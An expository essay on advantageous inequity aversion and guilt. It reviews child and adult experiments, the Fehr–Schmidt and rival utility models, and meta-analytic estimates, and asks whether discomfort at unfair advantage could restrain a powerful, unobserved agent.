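# Discomfort at Unfair Advantage and Whether It Restrains Dominance

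## The discomfort of having more than one's share

Advantageous inequity aversion is the willingness to give something up to avoid being unfairly ahead of someone else. Psychologists and economists study it mostly by offering people more than their share of money or sweets and watching what they do. In *I had so much it didn't seem fair*, Blake and McAuliffe (2011) paired children who had never met in parks in and around Boston. An adult put four sweets on one child's tray and one on the other's. The child with four could pull a green handle, which gave each child the sweets on their own side, or a red handle, which tipped all the sweets into a covered bowl so that neither child got any. Younger children mostly pulled green, but many eight-year-olds pulled red. One of them explained, "Sometimes I had more and I wanted it to be fair."

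When a child pulls the red handle to refuse a split that favours them, neither they nor the stranger across the table gets any sweets. This is odd whether the child is selfish or generous, because both lose sweets. The refusal only ensures that nobody ends up ahead. If people really have a motive to avoid being ahead, it might also restrain an agent that could take far more than its share while nobody was in a position to notice or object.

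### Inequality and inequity

Inequality is any difference in what people get, while inequity is a difference that people regard as unfair, for instance because nobody did anything to earn it. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who earns more than a colleague in the same role. This is advantageous inequity for the better-paid colleague, because the unfair difference is in their favour, and disadvantageous inequity for the other. If the better-paid colleague worked twice the hours, their pay would still be unequal, but most people would not consider it unfair.

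A person needs some idea of the fair share before they can feel they have exceeded it. The economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), point out that every judgement of fairness depends on a neutral reference outcome, which people arrive at through complicated comparisons with those around them. For laboratory experiments, Fehr and Schmidt take the equal split as the reference, because participants come in as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles at random, so nobody has a claim to more. The psychologists McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, in *The Developmental Foundations of Human Fairness*, also use equality as the benchmark when nobody knows who needs or deserves more.

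This is a sensible convention, but it makes inequality and inequity the same thing by design. Outside the laboratory, most advantages have some reason behind them, and people who think they earned their lead may see no inequity in it.

Fehr and Schmidt define inequity aversion as a willingness to give up some material payoff to move towards a more equitable outcome. This definition does not specify what people feel when they make that choice. Zhang and colleagues associate having less than others with envy and anger, and having more with guilt or shame. But a person can feel bad about an advantage and keep it, or calmly give it up on principle, so people's feelings cannot be determined from experiments that record only their choices.

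A dislike of inequity can lead an agent to take less than it could get only if the agent dislikes being ahead. An agent that minds only being behind will fight to catch up, and has no reason to stop once it is in front.

Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman (1989) had already shown fairly clearly, in *Social utility and decision making in interpersonal contexts*, that adults dislike having more than their share. They asked people how satisfied they would be with various ways of settling a dispute, each with one payoff for themselves and one for the other party, and fitted curves to the answers. Satisfaction rose steeply as a person went from far behind to level. Beyond that point it typically fell gently, with each further step ahead reducing satisfaction less than the one before.

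Loewenstein and colleagues also varied whether the dispute was personal or a business matter, and whether the two parties were on good, neutral or bad terms. Both changes strongly affected how people felt about being ahead but had little effect on how they felt about being behind, which people disliked regardless. The dislike of being ahead was the weaker of the two and depended more on who the other person was. People could also express it without giving anything up, since they were only rating their satisfaction. Researchers turned to games with real rewards to find out whether people would give up some of their own gains for fairness.

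### Three games, and why refusing is more telling than giving

In the dictator game, one person (the dictator) divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. A selfish dictator would keep all of it, but on average people give away about a fifth, according to *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a review of several decades of such experiments.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder either accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. In practice, responders often reject low offers, and proposers, who tend to expect this, offer around 40 per cent.

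In the Inequity Game, the task with the trays and handles, an experimenter fixes the division of sweets and one child accepts or refuses it for both. If that child refuses, neither gets any. Each deciding child in the Boston parks faced six unequal divisions and six equal ones, with one sweet for each child. The equal rounds served as a control because some children in pilot sessions had refused sweets whose colour they didn't like. If a child refuses four-to-one divisions much more often than one-to-one divisions, dislike of the sweets doesn't explain the difference.

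Turning down one's own reward to prevent an unfair division, as in the Inequity Game, is clearer evidence than giving that a person dislikes having more than others. Someone who gives away money in a dictator game may dislike having more than the recipient or may enjoy making the recipient better off, and the transfer doesn't show which. Researchers have often let children choose between one sweet each and two for themselves with none for a partner, but a child who picks one each may just believe that everyone should get something. Blake and McAuliffe note that earlier studies had not offered the more informative choice, between one sweet each and two for the child with one for the partner.

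A selfish child accepts the four-to-one division because four sweets are better than none. A kind child accepts it because the stranger gets one, and a child who wants as many sweets as possible to be handed out accepts it too. A child who refuses loses four sweets and makes the stranger lose one, and the only improvement is that the gap between them shrinks from three to zero. McAuliffe and colleagues point out that achieving equality in this game requires a sacrifice and is not altruistic.

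Responders in the ultimatum game can also refuse an offer, but refusing is a way to punish the person who made it. This makes refusals of stingy offers harder to interpret. Refusing an offer that favours the responder would be strange, because it would punish someone for being generous, and Zhang and colleagues report that adults seldom do it. In the Inequity Game, an adult with no stake in the division sets it, so there is nobody to punish.

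The eight-year-olds may still have refused only to gain a reputation for fairness, as Blake and McAuliffe acknowledge, because the children sat face to face while parents and other people watched. Economists usually address this concern by having strangers play once and anonymously, so that nobody can expect a favour in return or a better reputation. Fehr and Charness defend the practice as conservative, but grant that it may remove important parts of social life.

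Refusing an unfair advantage at a loss to oneself is also an awkward model of good conduct, because it leaves the disadvantaged party worse off. Researchers use such refusals because they isolate a motive, but that doesn't mean a powerful agent should show restraint by destroying what it declines to take.

### Dominance and its brakes

Having four sweets when someone else has one is an advantage, but it is not dominance. Dominance is priority over others in resources or decisions, gained or kept by force, threat or control. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022), in *Dominance in Humans*, trace it to aggression and intimidation. Others give way because they fear what the dominant individual could do to them or withhold from them. They contrast it with prestige, the deference people freely give to someone whose skill or knowledge they value. For example, people may give way to a gang leader out of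 fear and to a surgeon out of respect for the surgeon's skill.

Most known restraints on dominance come from outside the dominant individual. Zeng and colleagues write that among present-day hunter-gatherers, people who bully others or override their autonomy first face criticism and ridicule, and eventually ostracism or even execution. Language lets the weaker members of a group plan together, and projectile weapons make attacking a strong man less dangerous. Subordinates can also withhold help that nobody can force them to give, or leave for another group.

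Cheng (2020), in *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy*, describes the coalitions that weaker members form to curb an overbearing individual. She also cites a less overt example from student project teams, in which domineering members had considerable influence at first but lost it by the fourth week, though they kept their reputation for being domineering.

These restraints are external and depend on what other people can do. Somebody has to notice what is going on, and those who object must be able to find each other and act together, withhold something valuable, or leave. Dominant individuals know this and work against it. Cheng lists some of their methods, such as restricting the flow of information and breaking up alliances among subordinates, and observes that people put up with coercion as long as resisting looks more dangerous than submitting. External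 restraints are therefore weakest against an agent that nobody can observe, or one so strong that nobody dares to resist it.

An internal brake is a motive that limits what an agent takes even when no one could detect, punish or reward the choice. Research on social norms has a similar idea, internalisation, which *How we learn social norms* describes as following a norm from one's own motive rather than because of outside surveillance or sanction. Kish Bar-On and Lamm (2023), in *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology*, report the view that internalised norms become goals in themselves, which people pursue regardless of other payoffs and penalties.

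Kish Bar-On and Lamm also consider a rival view, social identity theory, which holds that people follow a group's norms to secure their place in it and quickly drop those norms when they move to another group. On that account, much of what looks like internal restraint would come indirectly from the group. A person would hold back because their group expects it, and would stop once they no longer cared to belong. Kish Bar-On and Lamm think the two accounts complement each other, which seems plausible, but the difference matters for an agent powerful enough to need no group.

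Inequity aversion can contribute to either an external or an internal brake on dominance, and the two are easily confused. Cheng lists it among the motives that lead people to gang up on a tyrant. That is an external brake, because the aversion is felt by the people who oppose the tyrant. For an internal brake, the dominant person must be averse to their own unfair advantage. Evidence that people resent unfairness in others is not evidence that they would refuse to profit from it themselves.

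### The argument in six premises

The case for thinking that discomfort at unfair advantage could restrain an unobserved and powerful agent rests on six claims.

1. The aversion exists. Some people give up something of value to avoid being unfairly ahead, and they do it because of the unfairness rather than out of kindness or a wish to look good.

2. It does not depend on being seen. People who refuse an unfair advantage in front of others would also refuse it if nobody could ever find out.

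3. People cannot easily reason it away. Faced with a tempting advantage, they do not just persuade themselves that they earned it, or take care not to learn what the other person gets.

4. It is strong enough when the gains are large. Turning down four sweets costs four sweets. An agent in a position to dominate would have to turn down a great deal more, and the discomfort would have to keep pace with the temptation.

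5. It applies to power as well as to sweets and money. Two children can see at a glance who has more sweets. Command over other people does not come in piles, and someone who holds it may never think of it as a share.

6. It could be carried over to an artificial agent. Designers would have to build or train the aversion into a machine so that it actually governed what the machine did.

The first five claims concern people, and the argument needs all of them to be true. For illustration, if each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. They are probably not independent, since a discomfort that fades without an audience may well be easy to argue away too. The calculation shows only how quickly doubts about each claim can reduce the chance that all of them are true.

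Discomfort at having more than one's share would be valuable even if it stopped only half of those who could seize an unfair advantage. But the people who don't feel it may have a disproportionate influence. Fehr and Schmidt show that, in their model, a single selfish player can under certain competitive conditions lead a large number of strongly inequity-averse players to behave selfishly too.

Even if people are uncomfortable having more than their share only when others are watching, a designer could try to give an artificial agent an aversion that doesn't depend on an audience. But the further the design departs from human psychology, the less useful experiments with people are for predicting whether it would work.

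## How strong the aversion is as a preference

People who dislike being ahead will still take more if the gain outweighs the dislike. Economists compare the two with the guilt parameter β, from the model Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999. This parameter is the amount of money that would just make up for being one more unit ahead. Despite its name, it measures people's choices and not the emotion of guilt.

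For two people, Fehr and Schmidt write the utility of person 1 (a number that is higher the more that person prefers an outcome) as:

U₁ = x₁ − α × max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β × max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

Here x₁ is what person 1 gets and x₂ is what person 2 gets. The term max(x₂ − x₁, 0) is how far person 1 is behind, or zero if they are not behind, and max(x₁ − x₂, 0) is how far they are ahead, or zero if they are not ahead. Person 1's utility falls by α for each unit they are behind and by β for each unit they are ahead. For example, someone with a β of 0.25 who has £10 while the other person has £6 is £4 ahead, which lowers their utility by the equivalent of £1. They would be just as happy with £9 each.

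Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They also assume that β is at least 0 and below 1. A β below 0 would describe someone who enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist, but leave them out because they would hardly change the results of the games in the paper. They set the upper limit by judgement rather than measurement. Someone with a β of 1 would be prepared to throw away a dollar just to be a dollar less far ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible.

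### How large β would have to be

Suppose someone is already ahead and can gain one more unit without anyone else losing. Their payoff and their lead both rise by 1, so their utility changes by 1 − β. Since β is below 1, this change is always positive, so people in this model never turn down such a gain, however much they dislike being ahead.

If the unit comes from the other person, the lead grows by 2, because one person gains a unit and the other loses one. Utility then changes by 1 − 2β, so only a β above 1/2 makes someone hold back. Each further unit has the same effect, so a person willing to take one unit will take them all.

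With n people, each person compares themselves with everyone else, and the model averages the gaps:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [α / (n − 1)] × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [β / (n − 1)] × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The sums run over all the other people j. For someone who is ahead of everybody, utility is (1 − β) times their own payoff plus β times the average payoff of the others. Taking one unit from one person lowers that average by only 1/(n − 1). The taker's utility changes by 1 − βn/(n − 1), which is a loss only if β is above (n − 1)/n. Fehr and Schmidt derive the same threshold for someone deciding whether to give a dollar to one of several others.

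The threshold is 2/3 in a group of three, 0.9 in a group of ten and 0.99 in a group of a hundred. In a large group, one victim's loss barely affects the average, so taking from that person is nearly as acceptable as a free gain. The threshold is still (n − 1)/n if the taker gets one unit from each of the others, because the gain and the average loss grow in proportion.

These calculations assume that if the agent declines a unit, nobody else takes it. Suppose instead that a prize of 10 will go to one of two rivals. Taking it is worth 10 − 10β, which is above zero for any β below 1, while letting the rival have it is worth −10α, which is zero at best. So even someone with a β of 0.9 would take it. In a market game that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, played in four countries, nine people each offered a tenth person a share of a sum of money, and only the highest offer could win. After five or six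 rounds, the bidders were offering practically all of it. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this happens in their model whatever the players' values of α and β, because no bidder can prevent an unequal result and each therefore tries to be on the better side of it.

The model also does not easily explain the children who pulled the red handle. Accepting four sweets when the other child gets one is worth 4 − 3β, and refusing is worth 0. A child should therefore refuse only if β is above 4/3, which the model rules out. More generally, refusing x for oneself and y for the other person, so that both get nothing, requires a β above x/(x − y), which is never less than 1.

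Such refusals need another explanation. Some children may dislike being ahead more than Fehr and Schmidt thought plausible, or a fourth sweet may be worth much less to a child than the first. Children may also be following a rule against accepting unfair divisions, or thinking about how they look to the people watching. A rule could work like a fixed penalty for accepting, whatever the size of the gap. The penalty would be enough to make a child give up four sweets, but a large enough prize would outweigh it.

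### What researchers have measured

*Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, July 2022) pooled estimates of β made since 1999. This first version used 85 estimates from 26 articles and found a mean of 0.290. The December 2022 version, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, covered 40 articles and 289 estimates, of which 144 were of β and the rest of α. The mean β was 0.331, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lay between 0.266 and 0.396. Both versions are working papers. Fehr and Charness cite a further draft with 297 estimates and a mean of 0.337.

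The average person in these studies, at 0.331, falls short of every threshold above. They would take a pound from the only other person present unless that person lost more than about two pounds, because they weigh the other's loss about half as much as their own gain. This gives some protection against wasteful taking between two people. It gives almost none against theft from a large group, because the others would have to lose about two pounds each, on average, for every pound the taker gained before the taker held back.

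Nunnari and Pozzi ran several checks for whether researchers were more likely to publish some results than others, and found no compelling evidence of this. Correcting for it anyway raises the mean to about 0.40, with an interval that still ends just below 1/2. Estimates average about 0.48 in southern Europe and about 0.28 in northern Europe and the United States, but some regions had few studies.

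The measured aversion also varies with the type of task. In the draft that Fehr and Charness cite, the mean is 0.387 in dictator games and 0.214 in games where each player's result depends on what the others do. Fehr and Charness suggest that players in those games are more likely to see each other as opponents. If so, the lower figure probably better describes people competing for position.

None of the 144 estimates of β is above 1, but this is weak evidence that nobody has such a strong aversion, because most of the estimates are averages over many people and some of the tasks cannot measure a β above 1.

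### What an average hides

To match the offers people make in ultimatum games, Fehr and Schmidt supposed that 30 per cent of people have a β of 0, another 30 per cent 0.25, and the remaining 40 per cent 0.6. The mean is 0.315, close to the result of the meta-analysis. If everyone had that mean β, everyone would take from another person when they could, whereas 40 per cent of Fehr and Schmidt's population would not. But if one bystander joins the pair, the threshold for not taking rises to 2/3, which nobody in that population reaches.

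*A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) measured β for individual non-economics students at Royal Holloway in England. Each student made 21 choices between £20 for themselves with nothing for a partner, and an equal division that ranged from nothing each to £20 each. The point where a student switched to the equal division gives their β. For example, a student who is indifferent between keeping £20 with nothing for the partner and receiving £8 each has a β of 0.6, because 20 − 20β must equal 8.

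Of the 61 students whose choices gave a clear answer, 56 per cent had a β of at least 1/2, and 11 per cent were above 0.83, the threshold for a group of six. Two students preferred nothing for anyone to £20 for themselves and nothing for their partner. Their choice comes closest to that of the children who pulled the red handle, though the students' partners would have received nothing either way. Blanco and colleagues gave both students a β of 1, because the task could not show whether their true values were higher.

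The same students also played other games, where each student's β predicted their choices poorly. According to the model, anyone with a β above 1/2 should offer an equal split in the ultimatum game, but only 18 of 33 did. Among those with a lower β, 11 of 26 did, and the difference could easily be chance. Students with a β below 0.3 should have contributed nothing to a shared fund that returned 70p to each of two players for every pound put in, yet 13 of 20 contributed. The distribution of β across the whole group predicted the group's behaviour quite well, but this is weak evidence of whether a particular person would hold back in a new situation.

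However, *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) cites work by Hedegaard and colleagues which found that people's preferences over divisions are stable across games and over time. The disagreement matters because the aversion must persist across situations to work as an internal restraint. If someone's β is high when they divide £20 and low when they compete for something, we could not infer much from a laboratory measurement about how they would use power.

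Fehr and Charness, who each helped create one of the rival models in this field, also review studies that sort people into types. In the most common test, participants choose repeatedly between an equal division and unequal ones, some in their favour and some not. Inequality-averse people will give up money to raise the other person's payoff when they are ahead and to lower it when they are behind. Altruistic people value the other person's payoff whether they are ahead or behind. Spiteful people want the other person to have less even when they are already ahead, or at least never want the other person to have more.

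| Sample | Inequality-averse | Altruistic | Spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five student samples in Austria, Germany and Poland | 7–12% | 28–50% | 2–10% | 29–58% |
| General population, Denmark | 23% | 47% | 9% | 20% |
| General population, United States | 42% | 28% | 8% | 17% |
| General population, Germany | 65% | 13% | 14% | 5% |

Researchers found similar results in Denmark and Switzerland using a statistical method that sorted people into groups without fixing the number of groups in advance. Between 37 and 51 per cent of people were inequality-averse, 30 to 34 per cent were altruistic, and 15 to 33 per cent were mostly selfish.

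Selfish people are thus a minority outside universities, but this doesn't show that the aversion is strong enough to restrain most people there. The labels depend mainly on whether a person puts a positive or negative weight on the other's payoff, not on how large the weight is. A person with a β of 0.1 can count as inequality-averse and would still take from someone else at every opportunity. More people outside universities may have the aversion but have it mildly, which may explain why Nunnari and Pozzi found no difference in the average β of students and other adults, even though the shares of types differ so much.

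Altruistic and inequality-averse people differ mainly in what they do when they are behind. When they are ahead, both usually care about the person with less, so both belong in any count of people who might restrain themselves. The spiteful group, which the original model leaves out, also matters because some of its members would pay to increase their lead.

### Disliking a lead or caring about the worst-off

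When β is between 0 and 1, a person who is ahead behaves exactly like someone who puts a weight of 1 − β on their own payoff and β on the other person's. Fehr and Charness write the model in this form. We therefore can't tell from someone's giving money away whether they dislike the gap or are generous.

*ERC* (Ockenfels and Bolton, 2000), one of two rival models of the motive, assumes that people care about their own payoff and their relative standing. In the version Fehr and Charness set out, standing is a person's share of the group's total, and people are most comfortable with an equal share, 1/n. They don't care how the rest is divided among the others.

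Charness and Rabin proposed a model in 2002 in which people care about the total and about whoever has least:

U = (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × [δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff]

The weight λ measures how much a person cares about the group's welfare compared with their own payoff, and δ measures how much of that concern goes to the worst-off member. In this model, a rich person gives to a poor one because the poor one has little, not because anyone minds being ahead as such.

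With two people, whoever is behind is also the worst-off, so researchers need a third person to separate the motives. Suppose someone who gets 10 either way chooses whether two others get 8 and 4, or 6 and 5. The first division brings the others closer to the chooser on average. A person who follows the Fehr–Schmidt formula would choose it, as would one who wants a smaller share of the total. Someone who cares mostly about the worst-off would choose 6 and 5.

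Engelmann and Strobel had about 380 economics and business students choose between payoff distributions for three people, with the chooser's own payoff fixed. Fehr and Charness report that concern for the total payoff and for the worst-off person both substantially influenced the choices, while reducing inequality had no significant effect. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt later found that most economics and business students put the total before equality, while students of other subjects and junior bank employees mostly did the reverse. Engelmann and Strobel's result may therefore be partly due to their sample of economics and business students.

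Some other evidence against inequality aversion concerns people who are behind. Charness and Rabin let people choose whether another person got 400 or 750, while they themselves got 400 either way, and 69 per cent chose 750. Half would give up 25 of their own 400 to raise the other person from 400 to 750. These choices suggest that many people don't resent being behind, but they don't show whether people mind being ahead.

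The models differ more sharply over refusals. When a child who would get four sweets to another's one refuses the division, every term in Charness and Rabin's formula falls, so nobody in their model would refuse. The Fehr–Schmidt model also rules out refusal, through its limit on β. Ockenfels and Bolton's model allows it, because a child may dislike having four-fifths of the sweets enough to prefer none. But in the simplest version of that model, the discomfort depends only on the share, so someone who refuses 4–1 would feel the same discomfort at 400–100 while losing a hundred times as much by refusing.

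### How much depends on the formula

The conclusion that a crowd weakens restraint comes from dividing the gaps by n − 1. Fehr and Schmidt do this so that inequality, relative to a person's own payoff, matters about as much in a large group as in a small one. Other conventions give very different results.

If people added up the gaps instead of averaging them, a person would find it worthwhile to take a unit from someone only if their β were below 1/n. Anyone with a β above 1/(n − 1) would turn down even a free gain. The average person in the meta-analysis would start turning down free gains in a group of five, and in a town of thousands they would hand back almost any windfall. Lottery winners do not seem to behave like this, so adding up the gaps is probably wrong too.

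People may instead compare themselves only with the person they are taking from. The threshold then stays at 1/2 no matter how many other people there are. Fehr and Schmidt accept that the choice of comparison group is an empirical question, and cite research showing that workers in non-union firms compare their pay only with their coworkers' pay. Someone might therefore feel much more restraint when taking from a person they know than when taking the same amount from a stranger in a distant city.

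Concern for the worst-off doesn't weaken as the group grows either, at least when the victim is the poorest member. In Charness and Rabin's model, taking a unit from that person changes the taker's utility by 1 − λ − λδ, regardless of group size. But taking it from someone in the middle changes utility by 1 − λ, which is positive for anyone who puts separate weight on their own payoff. Taking a tiny amount from everybody is nearly as rewarding, because the poorest person loses so little. An agent with this preference would spare the poor but might still take a great deal from everyone else.

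The formula also assumes that each extra unit of lead causes as much discomfort as the last. In a dictator game, this means that people with a β below 1/2 would keep everything and people with a β above 1/2 would give exactly half. Fehr and Schmidt admit that the data clearly refute this. In one of the experiments they cite, about 20 per cent of people gave nothing, 20 per cent gave half and 60 per cent gave something in between. They suggest that each extra unit of lead may cause more discomfort than the one before, which would lead people to give an amount between nothing and half.

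To restrain dominance, the aversion would need to get stronger as a person's lead grows. But in the satisfaction ratings that Loewenstein and colleagues collected, each further step ahead reduced satisfaction by less than the one before. A person whose choices followed those ratings would feel less restraint the further ahead they got.

Cappelen and colleagues modelled the discomfort as growing with the square of the excess over what a person considers their fair share. In their experiment, as described by Fehr and Charness, students invested money at randomly assigned rates of return and then divided the joint proceeds in pairs. The researchers estimated that 43.5 per cent considered an equal split fair, 38.1 per cent wanted shares in proportion to what each had invested, and 18.4 per cent thought people should keep whatever they had produced, including the part due to luck. Even a large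 lead may not exceed what someone in the last group considers their fair share.

In this version, a person stops taking when what they have taken exceeds their fair share by a fixed fraction of the total. Their utility is y − γ(y − F)²/(2X), where y is what they take, F is their fair share, X is the total and γ is the strength of their concern for fairness. Utility is highest when y − F equals X/γ. With a γ of 10, a person dividing £10 would keep £1 more than they think is fair, and the same person dividing £1 billion would keep an extra £100 million.

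## Guilt, guilt aversion and unease at undeserved luck

The parameter β measures choices, so it cannot show whether someone who gives up an advantage does so out of guilt. In everyday use, guilt is a painful feeling, typically about something one did to someone else. Economists use "guilt aversion" more narrowly, to mean a reluctance to give others less than one believes they expect.

Guilt aversion can restrain people even when their dislike of being ahead is too weak to stop them. For instance, a landlord may return a deposit because the tenant is counting on it, but keep it if the tenant has forgotten about it.

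### Restraint that depends on what others expect

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Guilt in Games*, give a formula for guilt aversion that applies to any game. They start from a review by the psychologists Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton (1994), which found that people typically feel guilty about harming someone they have a relationship with, or about failing to live up to that person's expectations. With two people, and in the simplest case, the formula is:

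U₁ = x₁ − θ × max(E₂ − x₂, 0)

Here x₁ and x₂ are what the two people get, E₂ is what person 2 expected to get, and θ is how sensitive person 1 is to guilt. The full version counts only the disappointment that person 1 could have prevented. Person 1 cannot see E₂, so they must act on a belief about what person 2 believes, which economists call a second-order belief.

Guilt-averse people dislike leaving someone with less than that person expected, whereas people in the Fehr–Schmidt model dislike a difference between their own payoff and someone else's. A guilt-averse person can therefore take everything from someone who expects nothing without feeling guilty, and guilt aversion would give a tyrant no reason to hold back if his subjects had given up hope. People can also avoid those who might expect something of them. Wiltermuth and Cohen propose that guilt-prone people may avoid partners more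 competent than themselves for fear of letting them down.

Charness and Dufwenberg tested guilt aversion in 2006 with a game in which one player could trust another, who could then share the proceeds or keep all of them. The second player could first send a message, and many used it to promise to share. Fehr and Charness report that 79 per cent of those who promised did share, against 33 per cent of those who made no promise. On average, players who shared believed their partners had put the chance of sharing at 66.7 per cent, compared with 42.7 per cent among players who kept everything.

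This fits guilt aversion, but people who intend to share may assume that their partner expects it, in which case the choice leads to the belief. Vanberg (2008) found evidence that people keep promises because they feel bound by them, whatever the other person expects. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) let chance raise or lower the players' expectations, and higher expectations led to more sharing only among players who had made a promise. Expectations may therefore do little to restrain someone who has promised nothing.

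Battigalli and Dufwenberg also describe a variant, guilt from blame, in which a person cares how willing others think he was to let them down. In one of their examples, Cleo has $2, which Ann and Bob can each steal. If Ann steals alone, she gains $2 and Cleo loses $2, so plain guilt stops her whenever θ is above 1. But Cleo sees only that her money is gone. If she thinks Ann and Bob are equally likely to have taken it, Ann gets only half the blame, and guilt from blame stops her only if θ is above 2. This motive weakens as the culprit becomes harder to identify, so it could not serve as an internal restraint.

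### A game in which the two motives disagree

Guilt aversion and inequity aversion both lead people to repay trust, so researchers usually can't tell from repayment alone which motive is at work. Stringhi (2024), in *Guilt and Fairness*, found a way to give the two motives opposite effects, using two versions of a game. In both, a trustor either stays out or trusts a trustee, who then shares or takes. The second version doubles all the trustor's payoffs and leaves the trustee's unchanged.

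| Outcome | Original game: trustor / trustee | Doubled game: trustor / trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor stays out | €4 / €4 | €8 / €4 |
| Trustor trusts, trustee shares | €8 / €8 | €16 / €8 |
| Trustor trusts, trustee takes | €0 / €11 | €0 / €11 |

A guilt-averse trustee with a θ of 0.5 might believe that the trustor puts the chance of sharing at 60 per cent. In the original game, the trustor then expects 60 per cent of €8, or €4.80. Taking is worth 11 − 0.5 × 4.8 = 8.6 to the trustee, more than the 8 from sharing, so the trustee takes. In the doubled game, the trustor expects €9.60, so taking is worth only 6.2 and the trustee shares.

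An inequity-averse trustee with an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.4 shares in the original game but takes in the doubled game. In the original game, taking leaves them €11 ahead and is worth 11 − 0.4 × 11 = 6.6, while sharing is worth 8. In the doubled game, taking is still worth 6.6, but sharing leaves them €8 behind and is worth only 8 − 0.5 × 8 = 4.

In the experiment, 128 students at Bocconi University in Milan each played eight rounds, with a different partner every time. Stringhi (2026) reports that trustees shared 44.1 per cent of the time in the original game and 20.3 per cent in the doubled one (p = 0.003). Guilt aversion predicts a rise, and so does ordinary altruism, because in the doubled game a trustee could give the trustor €16 instead of €8 at the same cost of €3. Of these motives, only inequity aversion predicts the fall.

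The result nonetheless shows little about discomfort at being ahead, which is the same in both games because a trustee who takes ends up €11 ahead in each. The change was that sharing now put the trustee behind, and Stringhi attributes the fall to dislike of this. The students behaved as though they resented the trustor's larger payoff, and such resentment can make people take more.

The Fehr–Schmidt model also fails to explain the trustees who went on sharing. Under the model, a trustee in the doubled game should share only if 11β is greater than 3 + 8α. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, so β would have to be above 1, which they also rule out. The model therefore predicts no sharing, yet a fifth of the choices were to share. Some of those trustees may have been altruistic or guilt-averse. Trustees who thought their partners expected sharing were more likely to share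 (a correlation of 0.45), as guilt aversion predicts, although people who plan to share may also assume that others expect it.

Battigalli, Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2024), in *Guilt, Inequity, and Gender in a Dictator Game*, tried to separate the motives in a game without a trustor. In their experiment, 384 students in Rome played a game in which the dictator started with either all 40 tokens or 24 to the recipient's 16, and could keep that division or split the tokens equally. Recipients knew how likely each starting division was, but not which one applied. They expected more sharing when the milder inequality was likely, and the dictators knew this. When expectations were higher, sharing rose from 35 to 42 per cent among dictators with all 40 tokens (p = 0.070) and from 41 to 46 per cent among those with 24 (p = 0.133), so the evidence for guilt aversion is suggestive at best.

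Sharing also differed little between dictators who had 24 tokens and those who had 40. The Fehr–Schmidt model of inequity aversion predicts this, because keeping 24 tokens is worth 24 − 8β and keeping 40 is worth 40 − 40β, and both equal the 20 from sharing when β is 1/2. The small difference is therefore not evidence against inequity aversion, and the experiment is a poor test of whether people mind being ahead.

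### Guilt over an advantage nobody took

In all these games, the person who ends up ahead has chosen to. But people don't choose many of their advantages, such as those that come from an employer's mistake, a family's wealth or the luck of surviving an accident, and they sometimes report guilt about those as well.

The psychologist J. Stacy Adams put forward the best-known early account, equity theory, in the 1960s. He proposed that people compare the ratio of what they get to what they put in with other people's ratio, and feel distress when the two differ, even in their own favour. In 1962 Adams and Rosenbaum hired students as interviewers and told some of them that they weren't qualified for the rate of pay. Students who believed they were overpaid completed more interviews than others on the same pay scheme if they were paid by the hour, but fewer if they were paid per interview, since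 every extra interview would have added to the overpayment.

The second result is close to a costly refusal, because those students earned less than they could have. But telling people they are unqualified is also insulting, and critics suggested the students had worked with extra care to prove themselves. Later experimenters who overpaid people without casting doubt on their ability found weaker effects or none. Adams thought people need a larger imbalance to feel overpaid than to feel underpaid, because they can attribute some of the excess to luck.

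Other studies asked people directly how they felt. Mallett (2007) cites several, beginning with work by Austin and Walster in the 1970s, as evidence that people can feel guilty when they believe they have received too much, as well as when they have hurt someone. Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton also counted unfair advantages among the causes of guilt. They argued that guilt happens between people as much as inside them, and that it is strongest in close relationships where each person expects the other to care. In such relationships, guilt can help the less powerful partner get their way. This restrains the stronger partner, but probably less when the two are strangers.

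Survivor guilt is a more painful example. People who survive a war, a disaster or a round of redundancies sometimes feel guilty towards those who did not. Meriste (2025), in *The Emotion of Guilt*, describes it as guilt about an unfair benefit. Survivors may feel bad simply for having been luckier, even if they don't believe they caused anyone's death.

The psychologist Martin Hoffman used the term existential guilt for a similar feeling about privilege. He had noticed it among affluent young people who had done nothing wrong but lived much better than others. Montada and Schneider studied it in West Germany in 1989, asking people how they felt about the unemployed, Turkish guest workers and the poor in developing countries. People who felt more existential guilt tended to see the differences as unjust and to be more willing to help. Moral outrage, which is anger at the injustice rather than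 at oneself, was a better predictor of that willingness. The study relied on a questionnaire, and people can say they are willing to help without giving anything up.

Guilt about an advantage seems to affect people in some of the same ways as guilt about harm. In *Forgive Them for I Have Sinned*, researchers induced each kind of guilt in different participants, and both kinds made people more forgiving of others' wrongdoing. This would be somewhat surprising if guilt about an advantage were only a loose name for sadness or pity.

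### Whether guilt without fault makes sense

Philosophers have traditionally defined guilt as a painful feeling about having done something morally wrong. On this definition, survivors who say they feel guilty though they did nothing wrong either mistakenly believe that they did or feel something other than guilt. The philosopher Herbert Morris argued instead in "Nonmoral Guilt" (1987) that people can appropriately feel guilty without being to blame, for instance when they have benefited unjustly from something they did not do.

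John Deigh, among others, defends the traditional definition and resists extending guilt to such cases. One reason to agree with him is that guilt normally calls for an apology or amends, and a survivor has nothing to apologise for. Someone born rich can give money away, but this is not quite making amends if they never took anything.

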